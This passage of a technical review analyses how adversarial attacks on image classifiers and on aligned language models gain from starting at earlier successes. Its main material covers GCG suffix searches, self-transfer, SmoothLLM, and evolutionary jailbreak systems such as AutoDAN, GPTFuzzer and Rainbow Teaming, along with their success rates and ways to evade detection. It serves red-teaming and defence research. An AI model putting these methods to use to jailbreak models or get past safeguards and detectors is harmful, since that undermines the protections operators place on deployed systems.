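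These seeds did little against robust models, which are trained on adversarial images to resist attack. Against a robust CIFAR-10 model, seeds from ordinary local models reduced AutoZOOM's queries per success by only 3.8% and were a better start than the original photograph for 73.1% of 1,000 images. When Suya and colleagues made the seeds on robust local models instead, these figures rose to 20.5% and 95.5%. Against an ordinary target, switching from ordinary to robust local models shrank the reduction in AutoZOOM's queries from 77.1% to 35.7%. These percentages include immediate successes. Suya and colleagues think that attacks on ordinary models exploit noisy details, while attacks on robust models have to change the features that define the object.

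Evolutionary attacks have also started from borrowed adversarial images, though with less careful comparisons. Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues (2023), in *Microbial Genetic Algorithm-based Black-box Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems*, tried to fool a classifier without visibly changing the map of which pixels mattered to its decision. Their starting population consisted of five adversarial images made on a local model with an existing attack, AdvEdge. At each step, their algorithm compares the scores of two randomly chosen candidates and replaces the loser with a child that takes about 70% of its changes from the winner.

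On ImageNet the attack succeeded on 95% to 100% of images, with averages of 158 to 480 queries depending on the models. The median was five queries, the number needed to score the starting population, so on at least half of the images one of the seeds probably succeeded before any evolution. If half needed five queries, the others needed an average of roughly 310 to 950. Abdukhamidov and colleagues do not report a random start for comparison, so their results are better evidence about transfer than about searching near a seed.

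Liang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A Large-scale Multiple-objective Method for Black-box Attack against Object Detection*, attacked object detectors, which are models that locate and label every object in a photograph. They allowed 4,000 queries per image and measured the detectors' remaining accuracy from 0 to 1, where lower means a stronger attack.

They started an earlier attack from a seed made on a detector built around ResNet, a common network design. Against the GFL detector, this lowered the remaining accuracy to 0.21, compared with 0.31 for the original attack and 0.27 for a version with an improved attack score. Against YOLOX, the borrowed start left an accuracy of 0.31, the same as the original attack and worse than the 0.28 from the version with the improved score. This is probably because YOLOX uses its own network design, since Liang and colleagues found that attacks transferred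 best between detectors of the same type.

Liang and colleagues' evolutionary attack had a population of two. When they took the seeds from two network designs instead of one, the average number of queries fell from 3,037 to 1,838 on GFL and from 3,170 to 2,691 on YOLOX. They attribute this to the population's greater diversity. However, they did not test a population made only from the second design, so the drop may have occurred because that design supplied a better seed.

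Good seeds also could not make up for an unsuitable mutation. With borrowed seeds, a genetic algorithm that changed the whole image left YOLOX with an accuracy of 0.42. Restricting the changes to small patches lowered this to 0.29. The results show an average saving of about 980 queries per image over the earlier attack, though the paper's abstract gives the saving as "about 1000 times".

### When the model returns only a label

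An attack that sees only labels can't measure progress until a candidate crosses the class boundary, however smoothly the hidden probabilities vary. The *POBA-GA* attack tries to recover a score by querying 100 noisy copies of each candidate and counting how often the label changes. On one ImageNet model, this raised the average number of queries before the first success from 536 to 6,276 and lowered the success rate from 98% to 73%. With 50 candidates per generation, each generation takes 5,000 queries, so 6,276 queries cover little more than one generation. If the other settings stayed the same, most of these successes came more from the random start than from evolution.

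Starting from an image already across the decision boundary, as Diehl and colleagues did, avoids the plateau. The attack can then use the distance to the original as its score and try to reduce it while keeping the image misclassified. The starting image here determines whether the search has a score to follow, as well as how long it takes.

*Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks* (Duwe, Münz and Hoos, 2026) describes DACES, an attack that finds its own first adversarial image. It builds on CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that draws each generation from a normal distribution and then adjusts the distribution's centre and spread to fit the best candidates. DACES first keeps the centre at the original image and widens the spread every generation until a candidate fools the model. If the spread grew by 50% each generation, for example, it would be about 58 times as wide after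 ten generations. After the first success, DACES switches to ordinary CMA-ES to reduce the distance from the original image.

Duwe and colleagues use "warm start" to mean starting the search from the unaltered photograph, not from an earlier success. They describe the alternative of starting with a large random change, which usually fools the model at once but takes more generations to shrink.

DACES relies on locality to save queries. At first, it queries only the candidate closest to the original image in each generation. As long as that candidate fools the model, the attack assumes that the more distant ones do too. It queries more of the population as the search approaches the boundary. This schedule allowed 80% more generations for the same number of queries.

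The researchers compared DACES with four other label-only attacks on 200 images per model, with 30,000 queries per image. They added up the size of the change to the image over the whole attack, so quick progress and a small final change both lowered the total. Averaged over seven ImageNet models, the total for DACES was 21% lower than for the next-best attack. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, two older attacks had lower average totals than DACES. On an ImageNet vision transformer, a newer type of network, an older attack's total was about half that of DACES.

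One of the four was an earlier CMA-ES attack, whose ImageNet total was 74% higher than that of DACES. But that attack uses a population of two, while DACES usually uses 23, and it also queries candidates differently, so the gap cannot be attributed to the starting point.

### Defences that distort the score

Some defences alter each image before it reaches the classifier, for example by rounding pixel values to coarser levels. The effect of rounding depends on the size of the mutation. If the defence rounds to steps of 0.03, a change of 0.0001 almost always disappears, leaving the search's score unchanged, but a change of 0.05 still alters the rounded value.

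This probably explains a large difference between two attacks that Alzantot and colleagues tested on ImageNet. ZOO, which estimates gradients from tiny changes, succeeded on 8% of images against rounding and on none against JPEG compression. GenAttack, which makes larger changes, succeeded on 95% against rounding and 89% against compression. Its median number of queries rose from 11,081 without a defence to 16,301 with rounding and 23,822 with compression. Compression was harder to overcome than the last figure suggests, because in that test the attack could change each pixel three times as much as usual.

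Randomised defences are harder to search against because the same image gets a different score each time. Alzantot and colleagues tested one that discards half of the pixels at random and reconstructs the image from the rest. They scored each candidate by averaging the results of 32 queries. On CIFAR-10, the median successful attack needed 5,888 of these scores, or about 188,000 queries, compared with 804 queries without the defence. The success rate fell from 96.5% to 70%, even though the attack could again change each pixel three times as much. But the defence also reduced the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images from 80% to 40% unless its developers retrained it.

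These defences impede a search more than they impede a seed that already works, because a seed that fools the target model unchanged doesn't need accurate scores to guide further changes. Abdukhamidov and colleagues tested their attack against JPEG compression and a smoothing filter, and the median number of queries stayed at five. Random resizing and padding of the image modestly lowered the success rate on ImageNet, from between 95% and 100% without a defence to between 82% and 95%.

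### Near-copies in the query history

Image attacks are easy to catch with detectors that search an account's query history for near-copies, such as the one Chen, Carlini and Wagner built. If every pixel value must stay within 0.05 of its original value, no two candidates can differ by more than 0.1 at any pixel, even over thousands of queries.

Distorting or hiding the score strengthens this pattern. The attack on the randomised defence sends each candidate 32 times, and the label-only version of *POBA-GA* sends 100 noisy copies of each. An operator who returns only labels and keeps a query history would therefore make the search slower and easier to notice.

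The main difficulty is false alarms, because ordinary users also send near-copies, such as successive frames of a video. Lee and colleagues reported a false alarm rate of up to 6%. If that rate applied to accounts, and one account in 1,000 were running an attack, their detector would flag up to 60 innocent accounts for every attacker. An operator would need a much lower rate before suspending accounts automatically.

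Attacks that start from borrowed seeds send fewer near-copies, but the pattern stays the same. In the experiments of Suya and colleagues, an NES attack on ImageNet that started from a failed seed still needed about 15,000 queries per success, more than enough to form a clear cluster. When a seed succeeds at once, there is only one query and no history to compare it with. Query histories therefore protect a model against the search but not against outright transfer. To defend against transfer, the operator has to make the model itself more robust.

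## Token suffixes: reusing a suffix that worked on another request

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. An adversarial suffix is a short sequence of tokens that an attacker adds to a request to make a chatbot comply. The suffixes that searches find usually look like gibberish. The smallest possible change to a suffix replaces one whole token with another, whereas an image can change by as little as one pixel becoming slightly brighter. Neighbouring suffixes may therefore score less alike than neighbouring images do.

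### Searching one token at a time

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced a widely used method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). It takes the opening words of a compliant answer as a target and scores a suffix by how likely the model is to begin its reply with them:

$$s(S)=\log p(T\mid R,S)$$

Here $R$ is the request, $S$ is the suffix and $T$ is the target opening. The score only approximates success, because a model can begin with the target words and then refuse.

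With 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, a suffix has about 640,000 neighbours that differ from it in one token. GCG uses the model's gradients to predict which replacements will raise the score, then tests a sample of them. *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026), for example, shortlists 256 replacements for each of 20 positions and tests 128 of the resulting 5,120 neighbours in each iteration. The best of the 128 becomes the new suffix, even if it scores below the old one. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) estimates that GCG uses about 256,000 queries to produce one suffix with its default settings.

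GCG is not a population search, because it holds one suffix at a time and never combines two. Experiments with it are therefore evidence about warm starts but not about genetic algorithms. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) uses a simpler random search that needs no gradients. It replaces a few adjacent tokens at random and keeps the change if the model becomes more likely to start its reply with an agreeing word. Like GCG, this search holds only one candidate, and it is close to the (1+1) EA with a different mutation.

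### A suffix from an easier request

*Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* describes I-GCG, which changes GCG in three ways. It adds a warm start from an easier request (here one about fraud, on which GCG makes fast progress), a more elaborate target, and updates that can replace several tokens at once. An ablation tested each change separately on 50 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta released in 2023.

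| Version | Success rate | Average iterations |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 54% | 510 |
| GCG with the warm start | 68% | 64 |
| GCG with multi-token updates | 72% | 418 |
| GCG with the new target | 82% | 955 |
| All three changes (I-GCG) | 100% | 55 |

The first two rows differ only in the starting suffix, a kind of comparison that the graph attack GRABNEL lacked. The warm start saved far more iterations than either of the other changes but raised the success rate least.

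The increase from 54% to 68% is a difference of seven requests. If the two results came from independent samples, a gap this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. The evidence would be stronger if the warm start solved the same 27 requests as the original search plus seven more, but the published totals do not show whether it did.

The reduction in iterations is too large to dismiss as chance, but the averages probably leave out failed requests. The version with the new target averaged 955 iterations, so the limit was presumably at least that high. With the warm start, 16 of the 50 requests failed. If each had run for 955 iterations, those failures alone would have pushed the average over all 50 above 300. The saving of 446 iterations therefore seems to apply only to requests that the attack solved, and the two versions solved different numbers of requests.

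The seed came from the full I-GCG method, so the run with only the warm start benefited indirectly from the other two changes. The paper's main results also leave out the iterations used to make the seed. Even if it took 1,000, spreading them over 50 requests would add only 20 to each. But an attacker with a single difficult request would use more iterations making the seed than the warm start saved.

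### The same idea with random search

Andriushchenko and colleagues call their version self-transfer. They run random search on a simpler request, then use the resulting suffix to start searches on harder ones. In every run, they also wrap the request in a handwritten template, so the suffix is only part of the attack. The table shows success rates on 50 requests.

| Target model | Template alone | With random search | With random search and self-transfer |
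|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |

On Llama-2-7B, self-transfer solved 25 requests that random search had not, a much larger gain than in the GCG ablation. On Llama-3-8B, random search already solved every request, so self-transfer could not raise the success rate, though it could still have saved queries. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that self-transfer was important for both query efficiency and success.

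Some of this gain required no search near the seed, because the researchers found that a suffix made for one request often worked on others unchanged. When it didn't, it was still at least a good starting point. As with borrowed adversarial images, it would help to see the results without the cases where the reused suffix worked immediately.

Self-transfer helped little on R2D2, which had been trained to resist GCG suffixes. The standard template alone succeeded on 8% of requests, and adding random search and self-transfer raised this only to 12%. A different template, which included an example of a harmful answer, succeeded on 90% without any suffix search. R2D2 had learned to refuse requests followed by a suffix, so changing the form of the prompt helped more than improving the suffix.

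Suffixes transferred unevenly between models. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried a suffix they had optimised on GPT-4 on several Claude models, using their template and repeated attempts. It succeeded on every request to Claude 3 Sonnet and on none to Claude 3 Opus. Token probabilities were not available for the Claude models, so random search had no score to guide improvements to the suffix where it failed.

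Newer attacks may also have less need to start from a borrowed suffix. In *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, Xiu, Yang and colleagues (2025) criticise methods that fix the target and suffix length in advance. Their attack repeatedly chooses a new target from answers the model is already fairly likely to give. If progress stalls, it adds random tokens to its current suffix, which is a warm start from its own earlier work. It succeeded on all 40 open models they tested, averaging about 137 iterations and seven suffix tokens. The iteration count is not directly comparable with GCG's because the attack's default version uses a different optimiser. The same scoring system chose the targets and judged success, which may have favoured the attack.

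### Why random edits break suffixes that a search can improve

Robey and colleagues tested how well GCG suffixes work after random changes. The original suffixes succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna, an open chatbot, and 51% of requests to Llama 2. The researchers then edited 5% to 20% of each suffix's characters by inserting characters, replacing scattered ones, or replacing a consecutive block. Nearly every level of editing cut the success rate by at least half. With 10% of characters edited, the rate fell below 1% for some kinds of edit, though the paper's text and a figure caption differ on which.

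SmoothLLM uses this fragility as a defence. It sends several randomly edited copies of the whole prompt to the model and returns a reply that agrees with the majority. With two copies, an attack succeeds only if both copies jailbreak the model. When the defence replaced 10% of characters at scattered positions, the attack success rate was 13.9% on Vicuna and 3.1% on Llama 2. When it replaced a block of consecutive characters instead, the rates were 39.8% and 11.0%.

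The higher of these figures are hard to reconcile with a success rate below 1% for a single edited suffix. How the researchers judged success may explain part of the difference. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) describes a common automatic check that counts an attack as successful if the reply contains none of a list of refusal phrases. Robey and colleagues found that the model often answered heavily edited prompts by calling them a series of unrelated words, and that several judges count such replies as successes. Blocks may have done less damage because they can miss the suffix altogether.

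A successful suffix may still be a useful starting point for a search, even if changing a tenth of its characters usually ruins it, because a step of GCG is a much smaller edit that replaces only one token. The Llama 2 suffixes averaged 95 characters, or about five per token if they had GCG's usual 20 tokens. Replacing nine or ten scattered characters would damage seven or eight of those tokens, and replacing 5% of the characters would damage about four.

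If a random one-token change leaves an attack working half the time, and changes act independently, then eight changes leave it working only 0.4% of the time. So an attack's success rate can fall below 1% after a 10% edit even if many successful suffixes are one token away.

A search also chooses which edits to keep. If only 1% of one-token changes improved a suffix and the rest weakened it, a single random edit would nearly always do harm, but a batch of 128 would contain at least one improvement 72% of the time. GCG should do better because its gradients guide the choice. I-GCG's multi-token updates show that selected edits can also work together. The method ranks the single-token replacements it has tested, combines up to seven of the best, and keeps the combination with the highest score. In the ablation, this alone raised success from 54% to 72%.

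The fragility experiment also recorded only success or failure. For their mathematical analysis, Robey and colleagues assume that a suffix $S$ is $k$-unstable, meaning that an edited version $S'$ fails exactly when

$$d_H(S,S')\geq k$$

where $d_H$ counts the characters that differ. This describes a plateau of success with a cliff at its edge. The underlying attack score could still fall gradually, and a suffix just beyond the cliff could be a much better starting point than a random string. Measuring autocorrelation on walks that begin at successful suffixes would show whether it does.

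Reusing a suffix on another request tests whether it transfers, while making random edits to it tests whether similar suffixes also work. A suffix could work on hundreds of requests and still fail when a few characters change. This sensitivity to edits matters only once the search begins to mutate the borrowed suffix.

Paraphrasing, in which another model rewords the prompt before the target model receives it, changes the prompt more than either does. Xiu and colleagues evaluate attacks against common defences, including paraphrasing and SmoothLLM. Rewording would probably replace nearly every token of an unreadable suffix, so if the attack then failed, the failure would be no evidence about whether suffixes that differ by only one or two tokens work.

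One result suggests that suffixes that survive random edits are hard to find. Robey and colleagues optimised suffixes against a stand-in for a model defended by SmoothLLM, which should have favoured such suffixes. The results did no better against SmoothLLM than ordinary suffixes. But the stand-in altered tokens, while SmoothLLM alters characters, so the search may have found suffixes that resist token edits but not character edits.

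### Suffixes differ greatly as seeds

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) measured how widely suffixes transfer by testing about 1,200 GCG suffixes, each made for a single request, on 741 harmful requests to Gemma-2-2B. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. They call this share a suffix's universality. About 900 of the suffixes came from intermediate steps of the searches, so some of the weak ones may have been unfinished.

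How often a suffix works on other requests also depends on the target model. In a smaller experiment with 30 GCG runs per model, the average suffix worked on 35.1% of requests to Qwen2.5-1.5B, 11.2% to Gemma-2-2B, and 2.1% to Llama-3.1-8B. An arbitrary old suffix would often succeed immediately on the Qwen model, but on the Llama model it would almost always fail at first and could help only as a starting point for further search.

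Ben-Tov and colleagues traced the effect to a few fixed tokens that separate the user's message from the model's reply. When they blocked the flow of information from the suffix to these tokens, previously successful attacks consistently failed. When they copied the tokens' internal signals from a successful attack into a failed one, most of the failed attacks succeeded. In successful attacks, the suffix largely determined these signals and the request had little influence. This helps explain why a suffix can transfer, since an attack that suppresses the request's influence should depend less on the request.

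The strength of this effect, which the researchers call hijacking, could help a tester choose seeds. Among 350 suffixes on Gemma, hijacking strength had a rank correlation of 0.55 with universality. The relationship also held among attacks that had all ended in refusal, so hijacking strength can distinguish between seeds with identical records of success and failure. Measuring it takes one pass through the model and no text generation, but requires access to the model's internals. The correlation is too weak for this measurement to replace trying the best few seeds on the new request.

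Ben-Tov and colleagues also kept GCG's objective unchanged but started the search from handwritten instructions instead of the usual meaningless string. This gave the search a head start in hijacking, and the final suffixes mostly gained about as much universality as those from a version of GCG that rewards hijacking directly. That version raised average universality from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma and from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama, but only from 35.1% to 38.6% on Qwen. The starting point can therefore affect how widely the final suffix works as well as how quickly the search finds it.

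A shared mechanism also lets defenders weaken many seeds at once. When the researchers reduced the strongest 1% of the signals that flowed from the user's message to the fixed tokens, the attack success rate on a test set fell from 60% to between 9% and 24%, depending on the model. Performance on ordinary tasks fell by at most about two percentage points.

### Sampling from many past suffixes

An attacker can train a model on many old suffixes and use it to generate new ones, instead of mutating a single old suffix. In *SALSA*, Rajput and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on 1,686 suffixes from the collection that Ben-Tov and colleagues had released. The network generates suffixes without seeing the request, and an attack counts as successful if any of them works.

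They tested it on 100 requests to Llama-2-13B. None of the training suffixes came from that model. The last column below shows what would happen if every sample had an independent 5% chance of success on every request.

| Samples per request | Measured success | Success with independent 5% chances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 15 | 48% | 54% |
| 25 | 73% | 72% |
| 50 | 84% | 92% |
| 100 | 96% | 99% |

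The measured rates follow the simple model closely at first, then fall below it, as they would if some requests were harder than others. Individual samples were weak, but different samples succeeded on different requests. This favors keeping a varied collection of seeds, because mutations of one suffix would probably cover fewer requests.

*SALSA* does no search after sampling, so it does not show whether its suffixes would make a better starting population than mutations of old ones. Its main comparison is with other attacks. A comparison with 100 suffixes taken straight from the training collection would show whether the network adds anything beyond the collection's variety.

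Sampling takes 0.041 seconds per request, compared with 367 seconds for GCG. But this is only the time needed to generate the suffixes, and the attacker must still send up to 100 queries for each request. Producing the training suffixes also took a lot of computation. Ben-Tov and colleagues describe about 400 GCG runs, which would amount to roughly 100 million queries at the default settings. They ran these on small open models and published the results, so later attackers can reuse them with almost no extra computation.

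### Many short searches or one long search

Xiao and colleagues compared one long search with a staged search, each with a fixed budget of 500 updates. The staged method runs ten searches of 30 updates each from the same starting string, continues the four most promising for 50 updates each, and selects the best suffix overall. The second stage is a warm start from suffixes found earlier in the same attack.

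The researchers wanted one suffix that works on many requests. They optimised it on 20 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, then tested it with 200 requests on that model and seven others. They applied the staged method to GCG, I-GCG and GJO, a variant of GCG designed to transfer better.

| Base method | Llama 2, one long search | Llama 2, staged search | Seven other models, one long search | Seven other models, staged search |
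|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 43.7% | 78.7% | 52.5% | 69.7% |
| I-GCG | 29.8% | 66.8% | 52.7% | 69.3% |
| GJO | 64.3% | 82.7% | 59.1% | 71.6% |

The staged method's gains come from both its broad search and its new rule for choosing suffixes. Ordinary GCG uses the average score over the training requests. The new rule also takes into account how many requests a suffix handles well and how it performs on the hardest half. On Llama 2, GCG succeeded on 55.0% of requests when Xiao and colleagues used the rule only to decide which searches to continue, and on 65.2% when they used it only to pick the final suffix. Both variants searched broadly but fell well short of the full method's 78.7%. With GJO, using the rule only for the final choice gave 62.8%, slightly worse than one long search.

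A separate test varied the number of initial searches while keeping the total at 500 updates. Several short searches beat a single one for all three base methods, and performance often peaked at around ten. More searches leave fewer updates for the second stage. For example, fifteen searches of 30 updates would use 450, leaving about 12 for each of four suffixes continued in the second stage.

The paper also reports that the staged search cut GCG's time from 471 to 195 minutes. Both methods used 500 updates, so a smaller number of updates can't explain the saving. The gains on a second source model are harder to judge because the standard deviations given there are placeholders, according to a note in the paper.

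In this experiment, I-GCG did worse than plain GCG on Llama 2, although it had done far better when each request could have its own suffix. I-GCG's other changes to GCG could be responsible, but the result is a reason not to assume that a seed from one easy request is a good start for a suffix meant to work on many.

In the I-GCG ablation, successful searches from a borrowed suffix took an average of 64 iterations, so a budget of 500 would cover seven searches of that length. A tester working on a single request could try seven old suffixes and continue with the most promising, which would reduce the risk of using the whole budget on a poor seed.

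## Written prompts: seed pools mutated by a language model

Suffix searches usually end in gibberish, but other searches look for jailbreaks that read like ordinary text, such as a role-play scenario that contains a forbidden request. Testers use these searches for red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its failures. They mutate a prompt by having a language model rewrite it. A rewrite can replace most of the words and still keep the scenario, so neighbouring prompts are close in meaning but not necessarily in wording.

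For written prompts, the locality assumption is that a language model's rewrites of a strong prompt tend to be strong too. A prompt's neighbours are the texts that a particular model is likely to write when told to rephrase, extend or shorten it. A different model or instruction gives different neighbours, and repeating the same instruction usually produces a new neighbour because the output is partly random.

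### Three ways to keep seeds

Three systems from 2023 and 2024 are the usual reference points for this method. They attacked models such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, which are now several generations old. Their success rates are therefore out of date, but their comparisons between seeds are still useful.

*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) starts from a handwritten jailbreak that users had shared online. A language model rewrites it repeatedly to fill the first population, so that the prompts stay close to one that had worked before but vary enough to avoid premature convergence. The search then swaps sentences between prompts, borrows words from high-scoring prompts, and sometimes has the language model rewrite a prompt again. It uses the same attack score as GCG, which requires token probabilities, but it doesn't need gradients.

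In *GPTFUZZER*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023) collected 77 handwritten templates, each with a blank for the forbidden question. In each round, their system picks a template, uses ChatGPT to mutate it, fills in the blank and queries the target model. If a small classifier labels the reply a jailbreak, the new template is added to the pool and can be mutated in later rounds.

In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) kept an archive with 100 cells, one for each combination of ten kinds of risk and ten styles of attack. Each cell holds the strongest prompt found so far. In each round, the system picks a parent prompt at random from the archive and chooses another cell to improve, favouring cells with weak prompts. A language model rewrites the parent to fit the chosen cell's risk and style. A second language model compares the target model's replies to the new prompt and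 to the cell's current one, and the prompt that drew the more harmful reply is stored in the cell.

| System | First seeds | How it picks a parent | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | Rewrites of a handwritten jailbreak | Better odds for higher scores | A population of fixed size, with the best prompts unchanged |
| GPTFuzzer | 77 handwritten templates | Past success, with a bonus for seeds it has rarely tried | Every template that succeeds |
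| Rainbow Teaming | Prompts that a language model writes from scratch | At random from the archive | The best prompt for each risk and style |

### What good seeds contribute

Liu and colleagues added the parts of AutoDAN one at a time and attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat with 520 harmful requests. They also tried the resulting prompts on GPT-3.5.

| Version | Success on Llama 2 | Success on GPT-3.5 | Seconds per request |
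|---|---|---|---|
| Basic genetic algorithm | 27.3% | 30.2% | 838 |
| With the proven jailbreak as seed | 41.5% | 45.4% | 767 |
| With mutation by a language model | 56.2% | 61.9% | 723 |
| With separate word and sentence searches | 60.8% | 65.8% | 715 |

Starting from the proven seed, the search succeeded on 74 more requests on Llama 2 than the basic version did, a gap too large to be chance. The handwritten jailbreak alone succeeded on only 12 of the 520 requests, so most of the gain came from its rewrites and the search around them. The basic version started from another written prompt of similar length, which told the model to answer all queries, rather than from random text. The experiment therefore compares a seed with a record of success to a plausible seed without one, and a random start might have done worse than either.

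Yu and colleagues varied the seeds more thoroughly. They first tried all 77 templates on 100 questions with Llama-2-7B-Chat and found 46 questions on which none worked. They then ran a separate search on each of these 46, with up to 500 queries per question. Any success therefore had to come from searching near the seeds. In another experiment, they searched for templates that worked on as many of the 100 questions as possible, with 50,000 queries in total.

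| Starting templates | Resistant questions solved | Average queries per question | Success of best template found | Success of best five together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 43 of 46 | 178 | 60% | 87% |
| The 30 that had worked on some question | 45 of 46 | 106 | 47% | 90% |
| The five most successful | 46 of 46 | 22 | 57% | 96% |
| The 47 that had never worked | 21 of 46 | 359 | 53% | 93% |

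Searches on single questions needed far fewer queries when they started from strong seeds. If the averages count 500 queries for each failure, even the successful searches from failed templates averaged about 190 queries, more than eight times as many as searches from the best five. Pool size may explain part of the gap, because a search with five seeds does not have to use queries to find out which of 47 are worth mutating.

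Finding the best five templates also took 7,700 queries, since all 77 were tried on 100 questions. That is 167 queries for each of the 46 resistant questions. Adding the 22 for the search itself gives about 190, slightly more than the 178 that the search needed when it began with all 77 templates. The ranking would save queries only if a tester reused it on many more questions or already had the records from earlier work.

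With the larger budget, the best seeds lost nearly all of their advantage. Each new template took 100 queries to score, so the search could test 500 templates. The failed seeds led to a template that worked on 53 questions, compared with 57 from the best seeds. All 47 failed templates had zero successes, yet some had rewrites that worked well, so a template's failure is weak evidence about how well its rewrites will work.

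Neither experiment tests a search without handwritten seeds, which Yu and colleagues leave to future work. Samvelyan and colleagues came closer by testing a version of their system that ignores the archive and has the language model write each new prompt from scratch. This version did worse at finding unsafe replies from Llama 2. They repeated the comparison on trivia questions that a small model answers wrongly and a larger one answers correctly. Reusing old questions raised the average attack score from 0.79 to 0.91 and the share of archive cells filled from 90% to 97%. These comparisons isolate the effect of reusing past prompts throughout a search, which is a broader practice than a warm start.

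Seeds can also come from attacks on another model, and the strength of that model's defences matters. Prompts that Samvelyan and colleagues evolved against Llama 2 succeeded 64% of the time on Mistral 7B, a less resistant model, while prompts evolved against Mistral succeeded 1% of the time on Llama 2. Liu and colleagues found a similar imbalance, with 73% success from Llama 2 to Vicuna and 6% from Vicuna to Llama 2. These figures measure success before any further mutation, so they don't show how useful the failed prompts would be as seeds.

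### Choosing which seed to mutate next

A search with a growing pool has to decide how often to return to its best seeds. One rule that Yu and colleagues tested gives each seed the score

$$\bar r+c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n+1}}$$

and mutates the seed with the highest one. Here $\bar r$ is the average success of the seed's past mutants, $N$ is the number of rounds so far, $n$ is how often the search has chosen this seed, and $c$ sets the weight of the bonus for rarely chosen seeds. After 100 rounds with $c=0.5$, a seed that has averaged 0.5 over 20 tries scores 0.83. One that has averaged 0.2 over four tries scores 0.88, so the search mutates the apparently weaker seed because it knows less about it.

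Even with this bonus, the rule kept selecting mostly descendants of a few early successes. Yu and colleagues therefore arranged the templates in a family tree. Their version usually follows the most promising branch to its end but sometimes stops at an ancestor. It also reduces the reward for long lines of descent. They compared the rules on Llama 2 with the same 77 seeds.

| Rule for choosing the next seed | Success of best template | Success of best five together |
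|---|---|---|
| Take each in turn | 29% | 59% |
| Random | 37% | 55% |
| Score with bonus | 55% | 81% |
| Family tree | 60% | 87% |

Returning to successful seeds clearly worked better than treating all seeds alike, as expected if the locality assumption holds. The family tree's five-point advantage over the simpler score is less certain, since it amounts to five questions out of 100.

Rules like these rely on measured success, which tends to overstate how good lucky seeds are. *SAGE* shows how large this effect can be for written prompts. It improved the instructions of a mental-health chatbot over eight rounds of tests on real users. Each round adopted the version with the largest measured gain in the share of users who returned the next day, if any version had gained. Multiplying the measured gains gave an improvement of 29.4%, but correcting for luck in picking the winners reduced it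 to 13.2%.

### Strength against variety

An archive trades some strength for variety. Rainbow Teaming keeps the best prompt in each cell, even if it is weaker than hundreds of prompts rejected from other cells. Keeping the 100 strongest prompts overall could instead fill the pool with versions of a single trick.

Prompts in separate cells can still be nearly identical, because a strong prompt may need only slight changes to fit another cell. Samvelyan and colleagues therefore discarded the roughly 24% of rewrites that shared too many word sequences with their parents. Without this filter, the success rate on Llama 2 rose from 92% to 99%, but self-BLEU, a measure of how much the prompts in a collection overlap in wording, rose from 0.42 to 0.79. Near-copies of strong prompts evidently kept much of the originals' strength even in other categories. This is indirect evidence of locality, and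 it also shows that locality can easily fill a pool with duplicates.

Variety also helped the search. When Samvelyan and colleagues let each cell improve only its own prompt, with no parents from other cells, the success rate was lower than with the full method, so prompts for one kind of risk or style were useful seeds for others. Reusing seeds did not reduce variety in the trivia experiment either. The archive that reused old questions had a self-BLEU of 0.50, compared with 0.60 when the language model wrote every question from scratch (lower scores mean more variety). A language model that starts from scratch each time may repeat the same phrasings, whereas the archive steers it towards combinations it would otherwise rarely produce.

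At the other extreme, Yu and colleagues once started from a single seed. They had restricted the search to templates that failed on every question, and only one of their 77 templates did so with Vicuna-7B. The best template this search produced worked on about 40% of questions, while the best handwritten template already worked on 99%. This result doesn't show whether the search did poorly because the seed was weak or because it was the only one.

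Retraining the target model can make even a varied archive of successful prompts almost useless for direct attack. Samvelyan and colleagues trained Llama 2 to refuse the prompts from 12 archives, then tested it on 300 prompts from three others. The success rate of those 300 prompts fell from 92% to 0.3%. When the researchers ran the whole search again on the retrained model, it reached a 39% success rate, so many other successful prompts still existed. The experiment does not show whether the old prompts would have been good starting points for finding them.

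### Successors

Later systems have extended both the archive and the seed pool. *RainbowPlus* (2025) extends Rainbow Teaming and describes two other extensions: Ferret, which ranks candidates by their likely effectiveness, and Ruby Teaming, which adds a memory of earlier versions of each prompt. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) applies the same idea to the attacker, aiming for a varied set of attacking models instead of a single one.

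The AutoDAN line has moved from storing texts to storing strategies. According to *ForgeDAN* (2025), a paper on a newer evolutionary attack, AutoDAN-Turbo collects jailbreak strategies over many sessions and recombines them, which takes more computation. Each seed is then an idea that a language model can write out in many ways. In their survey of attacks, *SoK* (2026), Xu, Hu and colleagues class AutoDAN-Turbo among the methods that can produce more than 100 variants of a prompt for one goal, while AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer produce between 10 and 100. They also note that attacks based on human strategies tend to recycle fixed patterns, which makes them easier to detect. Yu and colleagues had acknowledged the same weakness in their own templates.

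The old seeds are still in use. *CRaFT* (2026) runs AutoDAN for comparison with a population of 16 prompts from the original AutoDAN collection, over 100 generations with a 1% mutation rate. If that rate applies to each child, the language model rewrites only about 15 prompts per run, and nearly all other changes come from recombining the seeds. A poor result from such a run could be due to outdated seeds as much as to a weakness in the method.

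### How far similarity in meaning predicts a prompt's score

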